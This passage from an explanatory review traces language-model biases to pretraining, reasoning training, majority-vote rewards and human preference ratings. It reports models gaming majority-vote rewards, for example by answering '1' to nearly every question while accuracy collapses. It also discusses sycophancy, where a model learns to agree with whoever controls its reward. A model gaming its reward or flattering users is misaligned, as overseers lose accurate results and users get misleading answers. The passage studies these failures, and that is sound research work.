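The experiment's design probably made pretraining look more important than it is, because lighter fine-tuning leaves a model closer to its pretrained version. To save computing power, the researchers used low-rank updates, which leave the original parameters fixed and train a much smaller set of added ones. They also cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. The models recovered at least 85 percent of the original gains on a test of general knowledge, but not all of the original biases. T5's belief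 score for valid arguments reached only 0.10 after this lighter training on Flan, compared with 0.50 in the version its developers had fully trained.

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) studied networks that learn to predict which answers people prefer. It found that differences between those built on Llama and those built on Gemma shrank as preference data increased.

Results from the Llama 2 and Mistral models partly address the objection, because their developers updated all the parameters. But there are only ten ways to divide six models into two groups of three, so the correct division would rank first one time in ten by chance.

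Besides their pretraining text, OLMo and T5 differ in design and size, either of which could affect their biases. Llama 2 and Mistral are more alike, so design is less likely to explain the difference between them. Pretraining the same network on different collections of text would be a more decisive test, but Itzhak and colleagues (2025) considered it too expensive.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) examined a different kind of bias, which side language models take in geopolitical conflicts, and traced it to the training after pretraining.

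The biases may not have come from people, even if pretraining is their main source. Some of the tendencies that distinguish OLMo from T5 are the reverse of human ones, such as OLMo's negative belief score for valid arguments. After training on Tulu-2, OLMo also reversed the *endowment effect*, people's habit of overvaluing what they own, with an average score of −0.55. The grouping analysis treats stable reversals and stable human biases alike, so it shows that tendencies from pretraining persist, but not that they are human errors.

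### Retelling stories

In *Large language models show human-like content biases in transmission chain experiments*, Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) compared a model with people more directly. In a *transmission chain*, one person reads a story and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Researchers in cultural evolution use these chains to find out which kinds of information survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield took material from five such experiments and asked an early version of ChatGPT to shorten it, then to shorten its own summary, for three rounds in all.

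ChatGPT favored the same kinds of content that people had. In its summaries, it kept details that fit gender stereotypes about 6 percentage points more often than details that didn't. It favored social information over other information by about 32 points, and warnings of danger over other product information by about 52 points. ChatGPT also tended to interpret ambiguous details negatively. If a man in the story took an old woman's bag, the summary was more likely to say that he stole it than that he was helping her.

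ChatGPT also differed from people in small ways. In the original experiment on stereotypes, people at first kept more of the details that contradicted the stereotype, but ChatGPT favored the stereotyped details from the first round.

Acerbi and Stubbersfield suggest that ChatGPT learned these preferences from human text, which contains more of what people like to pass on. This is plausible, but they tested only the finished ChatGPT, so the preferences could also have come from later training. They also stress that a content bias isn't necessarily bad. Someone who asks for a summary of a report on running shoes would probably want it to mention that the strap can cause sprained ankles.

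### Models trained to reason

*Reasoning models* work through a problem at length in writing before they answer, and developers usually train them with rewards for correct answers in mathematics and programming. If biases come from hasty judgment, as many psychologists believe, this training might weaken them.

In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave 20 models and 360 people choices between gambles, such as an 80 percent chance of $5,000 or a certain $3,500. The choices of leading reasoning models correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an ideal agent that always takes the higher average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. Taking the certain $3,500 isn't clearly an error, because a person may reasonably dislike risk. But reasoning models were also much less affected by the order of the options and by whether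 the question described them as gains or losses, and those effects are harder to defend. Conversational models were more sensitive to gains and losses than the people in the study, so they can't simply have copied that sensitivity at the human level.

Earlier stages of training, rather than reward training, may have made the difference. Ge and colleagues also tested Olmo 3, a later version of OLMo, after each stage of its fine-tuning. They estimated how reliably it chose the option it appeared to value more, on a scale that stops at 1,000. For gains, the reasoning version reached 1,000 after supervised training, before reward training began. The conversational version started from that same supervised model, but further supervised training lowered its figure to 309, and it ended at 215 after reward training. When the researchers presented gambles as lists of past results, the reasoning version's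 figure rose from 22 to 1,000 during training on pairs of better and worse answers, which also came before reward training. Reward training could still have contributed indirectly if models trained on reward wrote some of the supervised examples.

Kraishan found no such advantage for reasoning models. He compared reasoning and non-reasoning models from four companies on 30 questions about management decisions. On a measure of the size of a bias in either direction, the reasoning models averaged 0.03 higher, a difference that could easily be chance. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 0.275, and DeepSeek-V3, a non-reasoning model built on the same pretrained model, scored 0.249. All seven models showed anchoring, and none became reliably less biased overall as it wrote more reasoning. Framing shifted all seven models' answers in the opposite direction from people's. Telling the models to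 restate every number in the question slightly reduced anchoring on all five anchoring questions.

Both studies tested GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1, so the choice of models can't fully explain the disagreement, but the type of question might. A model can calculate the average payoff of a gamble, much as it calculates answers in mathematics training, but not how much equipment a manager should set aside. Rewards for correct mathematics don't discourage it from relying on an anchor for that kind of question.

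Experiments in which models judge other models' answers fit this explanation fairly well. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) added false statements that most people favored the wrong answer. On one collection of human preferences, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell from 73 to 37 percent, and reasoning models were swayed by the supposed majority at least as much as ordinary ones. On factual questions they were swayed less. Logic problems also have checkable answers, and Poddar, Sahoo and Ghosh (2025), in *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives*, found that belief bias nearly disappeared in the models that were best at logic. Whether a conclusion's believability matched its validity changed those models' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, compared with 47 points for the worst model.

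Other results don't fit as well. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (2025) reports that a model's judgments of difficult conversations were 5 to 12 points more consistent when it reasoned first, depending on the bias. *How Does Cognitive Bias Affect Large Language Models?* (Takenami, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models were less prone to anchoring in price negotiations. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (2025) also found less anchoring in reasoning models, but none of the remedies tested removed the bias completely.

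Most of these studies compare different finished models, or the same model with and without written reasoning, and neither comparison isolates the effect of reward training. Following one model through its training isolates it better. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) measured social stereotypes in a one-billion-parameter version of OLMo 2, using pairs of sentences in which one is more stereotyped than the other. The model scored 0.599 just before reward training and 0.594 after 1,000 steps of it, where 0.5 would mean no preference for stereotypes. One would expect little change if the reward didn't depend on stereotypes.

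Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, tracked a different bias through the training of Olmo 3. They asked the model to make thousands of arbitrary choices, such as naming a random popular butterfly, and counted the choices for which it gave the same answer in more than 65 percent of attempts. They called such a preference deep if it persisted when they put the question in an everyday setting, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it didn't.

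| Stage | Deep | Shallow | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% | 17.8% |
| After supervised training | 10.8% | 25.0% | 35.8% |
| After all training, including reward | 12.6% | 38.9% | 51.5% |

The reward stage raised the total from 46.2 to 51.5 percent, and training on pairs of better and worse answers accounts for the rest of the rise after supervised training. The rise during the reward stage is consistent with policy gradient making common habits more common when they don't affect reward, but without a random-reward control, other causes remain possible. The strongest preferences were the most likely to match the pretrained model's favorite answer. Naming the monarch butterfly every time is a mistake only if the user wants a random choice, and Vo and colleagues didn't check whether people have the same favorites.

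If a bias persists because it doesn't affect the reward, developers can change the reward. *Making Bias Non-Predictive* (2026) trains models on problems that include a misleading influence, such as a majority opinion, and balances the problems so that following the influence doesn't predict reward. It also penalizes models for following the influence. Without balance, a model can learn to rely on an influence that is often right, as some of Soubki and colleagues' models did with suggested answers. This approach needs problems with known answers. For the equipment question, developers could instead reward a model for giving the same answer with and without the anchor, though they would have to make sure it didn't learn to give the same answer to every question.

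## Rewards taken from raters and majority votes

In Go, driving and arithmetic, the task itself determines an agent's reward. Many language models instead earn reward for answers that people like or that match the model's own most common answer. These rewards can favor an error if enough raters share it or enough of the model's answers contain it.

### Rewarding the most common answer

Correct answers are expensive to collect, so Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained language models without them in *TTRL*. The model answers each question 64 times. A program then gives a reward of 1 to every attempt that matches the most common answer, whether or not that answer is right, and 0 to the rest.

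This is close to literal conformist transmission. Take a question with two possible answers, A and B, and suppose the model answers three times, giving A with probability $p$. If all three attempts agree, they earn the same reward and training changes nothing. If two give A, training makes A more likely, and if two give B, it makes A less likely by the same amount. The average change in $p$ is therefore proportional to the difference between the chances of these two outcomes:

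$$3p^2(1-p) - 3p(1-p)^2 = 3p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is the same formula as the one for conformists who watch three people, except for the constant. It assumes that training follows the replicator equation. Policy gradient moves in the same direction but slows down more once one answer dominates. An answer that starts at a probability of 0.6 tends to rise toward 1, so the model comes to give it reliably, whether it is right or wrong. With a reward from the task, the better of two actions gains from any starting probability above zero, but here it gains only if it starts above one half.

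Taking more votes doesn't help when the majority is wrong, as Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*. If each attempt has a 0.4 probability of being correct, a majority vote over 15 attempts will be right about 21 percent of the time, and a vote over 63 attempts only about 5 percent.

He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, prove that the most common answer approaches a probability of 1 if it stays the most common and each update makes it more likely. They measure the KL penalty from the latest policy, which changes during training. A penalty for departing from the original model would stop this rise earlier. With a penalty weight of 0.5, an answer that starts at a probability of 0.6 and always wins the vote would end at 0.92, whether or not it was right.

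### Large gains, then collapse

Zuo and colleagues trained each model on the same questions it would be tested on, without the answers. AIME, AMC and MATH-500 contain competition mathematics problems, and GPQA contains graduate-level science questions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers before and after training.

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
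| Qwen2.5-32B | 7.9 → 24.0 | 32.6 → 59.3 | 55.8 → 83.2 | 33.2 → 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |

Some of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain may owe little to voting, since random rewards also raised its MATH-500 score by 21 points. Llama's gains are smaller but harder to dismiss, because Llama showed little sign of having memorized that test.

Longer training on more questions can undo the gains. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same reward to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 problems. Its accuracy on three other tests at first rose about as fast as that of a model trained on correct answers. It peaked after 400 to 600 updates, at about three-quarters of what training on correct answers eventually achieved, and then dropped steeply while the reward rose sharply. The model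 had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer to almost every question, which earns full reward because all the attempts agree.

In *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026), the model Qwen3-1.7B-Base began answering "1" to nearly every question. Its average reward rose from 1.35 to 2.00 while its accuracy fell from 44.0 to 2.4 percent, roughly the share of questions whose answer is 1. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) describes a model that correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer.

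People don't answer "1" to every question, so a model that does so didn't inherit the error from them. The formula for two answers doesn't predict this behavior either, because the formula treats each question separately. A model uses the same parameters for all questions, and giving one answer everywhere may be easier to learn than solving each problem.

He and colleagues tried many settings with Qwen3-1.7B-Base, and training collapsed after about 1,000 updates even with the most stable ones. The starting model affected the timing. With Llama-3.1-8B, the votes stopped producing accurate rewards within 40 updates, and with Qwen2.5-1.5B, within 200. A related model that had already learned from worked examples of reasoning kept its rewards more than 80 percent accurate throughout.

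The number of questions mattered too. Over 600 updates, Qwen3-1.7B-Base remained stable when it trained on 32 or 128 questions, but not on 512 or more. Shafayat and colleagues suggest that a model trained on few questions soon settles on one answer to each, so all its attempts earn the same reward and training stops changing it. This helps explain the good results of Zuo and colleagues, whose tests had at most 500 questions. But training on a small set doesn't always prevent collapse. When Wang and colleagues repeated the method with five models on six tests, three of the 30 runs collapsed.

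### Why voting often helps anyway

On many questions, the correct answer is already the most common one. As with a low temperature, the correct answer doesn't need a majority if the mistakes vary. In *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026) estimate that their models could already solve 44.5 percent of the problems before training.

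Zuo and colleagues offer another reason, which they call a "lucky hit." When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, the majority vote was right on only 37 percent of questions, yet 92 percent of the rewards were correct. The model's answers were so scattered that most matched neither the correct answer nor the winning one, so it was correct to give them no reward. This explanation is incomplete, because when the vote is wrong, every rewarded attempt is wrong, and correctly giving other wrong attempts no reward doesn't make the correct answer more likely.

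Training on majority votes also made a model more accurate than its original majority answers. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, those answers were right 66.4 percent of the time, while single answers after training were right 83.4 percent of the time. If training on one question had no effect on the others, the model could at best have learned to always give its original majority answers.

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, explain this by noting that each update combines the effects of a whole batch of questions on shared parameters. They found that a question's own reward accounted for less than 1 percent of the change in its answers. Correct votes on different questions tend to push the parameters in a common direction, while wrong votes push in unrelated directions and largely cancel out. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the vote was wrong on 76 questions,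 but they calculated that the combined update would still make correct answers more likely on 82 percent of those questions.

To test the idea, Wilson and colleagues corrupted rewards based on whether answers were correct. They compared the resulting update with the uncorrupted one, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and a negative number means a partly opposite one. Reversing 20 percent of the rewards at random left the score at about 1. Reversing the same share by marking the longest correct answers wrong and the shortest wrong answers right lowered the score to 0.29, and reversing 30 percent this way lowered it to −0.13. Rewards from majority voting scored 0.997, which is indistinguishable from 1.

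Training on correct answers still produced better models than training on majority votes. Before training, the majority answer was right on 74.7 percent of MATH-500. After 20 updates on other problems, it was right on 77.2 percent when rewards came from votes and 84.5 percent when they came from correct answers. The study stopped before any collapse.

Lin and colleagues are much less optimistic. Across their models, only 0.7 percent of problems went from unsolved to solved, while 21.6 percent were solvable at first and then got worse. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on MATH-500, 53.8 percent got worse. Once its votes on the contested problems settled, the share of correct attempts fell from 41.1 to 3.3 percent, and such problems rarely recovered. But the model's overall accuracy rose from 43.9 to 52.1 percent, so many of the losses were probably small.

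Wilson and colleagues, by contrast, found that the majority answer became correct on 13 of 66 hard problems where it had been wrong. Their count covered problems outside the training set, whereas Lin and colleagues counted the problems they had trained on repeatedly. The results may differ because a wrong vote does little damage once but a lot after dozens of repetitions. An experiment by He and colleagues fits this explanation. They trained a model on 32 problems where nearly all the original majority answers were wrong. The model ended up wrong on all 32 but improved on two other tests.

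Majority voting may cancel copied human errors less easily than slips in arithmetic. If most people believe that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, an exact clone will usually say so, and the vote will reward that answer. Wilson and colleagues expect voting to do worst where misconceptions are widely shared, because errors on different questions may then push in the same direction. But these studies mostly used mathematics and science problems, so they don't test that prediction.

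### Making votes safer

Shafayat and colleagues tried three remedies. They held out 1 percent of the problems, with their correct answers, and stopped training when accuracy on them peaked, which kept most of the gains. Training only on the easiest third of the problems prevented collapse over three passes through the data, including when they picked the problems by how strongly the original model's attempts agreed. Taking all the votes from the original model rather than the model in training also kept training stable and gave similar accuracy. Wilson and colleagues found that such fixed votes were nearly as accurate as fresh ones but produced a much less useful update. The two results are compatible because a less useful update can still lead to a good model if training doesn't collapse.

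Other remedies involve identifying votes that shouldn't count. Lin and colleagues track how often the winning answer to each question changes. They reduce the reward while that answer is unstable, give some credit to popular minority answers, and often skip questions on which a contested answer has taken over. Wang and colleagues make smaller updates when votes are split, and train again on answers that were once unanimous. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026) have a second model turn each solution into a short program. They give the answer extra votes if running the program confirms it.

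| Remedy | Model and test | Before training | Plain voting | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tracking unstable votes | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, four mathematics tests | 17.3% | 24.1% | 29.2% |
| Smaller updates and rehearsal | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, MMLU-Pro mathematics | 53.6% | 46.0% | 64.7% |
| Checking with code | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | 7.7% | 15.8% | 20.8% |

The first remedy also cut the share of problems that got worse from 60.2 to 28.0 percent. The second result is among the most favorable in its study. Wang and colleagues' method matched or beat the best alternative in 24 of 30 comparisons, but every method collapsed in two of those 24.

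*Co-rewarding* (2025) compares a model's votes on a question with its votes on a rephrased version. The votes stayed accurate in runs where plain voting became much less accurate. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) rewards a winning answer only if agreement is strong. Neither method can detect a mistake that the model makes confidently however the question is worded. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey of such safeguards, notes that the reward still depends on the model's own answers. Running code provides outside evidence, but only for questions that a program can check.

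### Turning people's preferences into a reward

For essays, advice and conversation, developers often rely on people's opinions. Raters can't read every answer a model produces in training, so they compare a sample of pairs and say which answer is better. Developers then train a second network, called a *reward model*, to predict these choices. It gives each answer a score, $r$, and the usual formula for the probability that raters prefer answer A to answer B is

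$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_A-r_B)}}.$$

A lead of 0.2 means raters choose A 55 percent of the time, and a lead of 2 means 88 percent. The language model then trains on the scores, usually with a KL penalty. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs, but is designed to reach the same final policy.

Even a slight preference among raters can have a large effect. Suppose they choose a confident version of an answer over a hesitant one 55 percent of the time. If the model starts out equally likely to write either, training with a penalty weight of 0.1 makes it write the confident version 88 percent of the time.

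### The preference for familiar text

In their work on Verbalized Sampling, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that raters tend to prefer text to which a pretrained model assigns high probability, even when the answers are equally correct (cited in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, 2026). Collecting more ratings doesn't remove this preference, because a reward model that predicted raters perfectly would also favor such text.

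To see the effect on training, let $u(y)$ be the score that an answer $y$ earns for its quality, and let $\alpha$ be the strength of the preference for familiar text:

$$r(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log \pi_0(y).$$

Putting this into the formula for a penalized policy gives

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)^{1+\alpha/b}\,e^{u(y)/b}.$$

This is the general formula for cultural choice with $J = 1 + \alpha/b$. Because $J > 1$, the result is conformist in the strict sense, and among equally good answers it has the same effect as a low temperature.

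If $\alpha = 0.1$ and one answer is ten times as likely as another, raters choose the likelier one about 56 percent of the time, a preference that would be easy to miss. Suppose a model names the hero of a story Elias 50 percent of the time, Thomas 30 percent and Omar 20 percent, and that raters like the names equally apart from this preference.

| Penalty weight $b$ | $J$ | Elias after training | Omar after training |
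|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.2 | 53% | 18% |
| 0.1 | 2 | 66% | 11% |
| 0.02 | 6 | 95% | 0.4% |

The same preference can protect an error. If the clone makes an error nine times as often as it gives the correct answer, the correct answer overtakes the error only if its lead in quality is more than

$$(b+\alpha)\ln 9.$$

When the reward comes from the task, $\alpha$ is zero, and a developer can weaken the penalty until even a small advantage is enough. But with $\alpha = 0.1$, the required lead never falls below 0.22, however weak the penalty is. An error that raters barely notice can therefore remain permanently because it sounds familiar.

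Trained models often repeat themselves. *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports that when a task called for choosing evenly among several options, instruction-tuned models picked the same one more than 94 percent of the time. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study in which instruction tuning preserved variety but DPO reduced it. After DPO, the answers to a given question all meant the same thing for between 40 and 79 percent of the questions in *TruthfulQA*. That could be an improvement when a question has only one true answer.

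Raters aren't the only possible cause. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* also cites researchers who traced one model's frequent use of lighthouses and characters called Elias to 3,053 stories in its later training data. That model may have copied the habit from those stories. According to *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, some model families lose most of their variety during supervised training and others during DPO, and some models produce answers that are too varied.

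Verbalized Sampling is a way to recover the lost variety without further training. The user asks the model for several answers with a probability for each, so that it doesn't return only its most common answer. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that simply asking for many answers worked at least as well. On simple questions with up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities with the simple request and 78 percent with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 percent. Neither prompt changes the policy, so anyone who asks for a single answer will still get the most common one.

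### Confidence, agreement and prestige

A confident tone is useful to a rater who can't check an answer, because people who know a subject often sound surer. Wilson and colleagues cite research by Leng and colleagues (2025) indicating that reward models favor confident answers. In their own comparison on math problems, a publicly available reward model scored 0.982 on the scale where 1 means the same direction as training on correct answers. Rewarding the model's own confidence scored 0.969 after an adjustment for length. Both scores are clearly, but only slightly, below 1.

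The reward model's errors were far more similar across questions than those of majority voting, so larger batches won't cancel them out, and even a small push toward a confident tone could add up over thousands of updates. But these results come from single updates on problems with definite answers, and they don't measure how much human raters care about tone in an essay or advice.

Raters may also favor answers that agree with them, which may contribute to *sycophancy*, the tendency of chatbots to tell users what they want to hear. This effect is hard to measure from ordinary ratings, because a rater who prefers an agreeable answer may sincerely believe it is correct. A clearer test would use questions that have known answers but that the rater gets wrong, and have the rater choose between a polite correction and an equally well-written answer that repeats the mistake.

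Sycophancy could spread even if raters cared only about accuracy. If users are usually right, agreeing with them usually gives the correct answer, so training can favor agreement, much as it taught some of Soubki and colleagues' arithmetic models to follow suggestions. Balancing the questions so that agreement doesn't predict reward would remove that incentive, but it wouldn't change a rater's own preference for agreement.

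Opinion can also influence models used as raters in place of people. False claims about what most people favored made DeepSeek-R1 a much less accurate judge. A reward based on such judgments could pass on a majority's mistake even if the policy being trained had never copied it.

Rewarding confidence resembles prestige bias because in both cases people rely on an easily visible sign when they can't judge skill. Other features can spread along with that sign. A rater who chooses a confident answer also rewards any false claims in it, just as a newcomer who copies a great fisherman may learn his poor way of growing yams.

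However, prestige depends on whom other people defer to, and a rater comparing two anonymous answers can't see that. A person usually needs years to earn a reputation, but a model can learn to sound certain without learning anything about the subject. Once training rewards a confident tone, that tone becomes a worse guide to accuracy. Agreeing with the rater is even less like deferring to prestige, because the model learns to agree with the person who controls its reward, whether or not there is evidence that this person is skilled.
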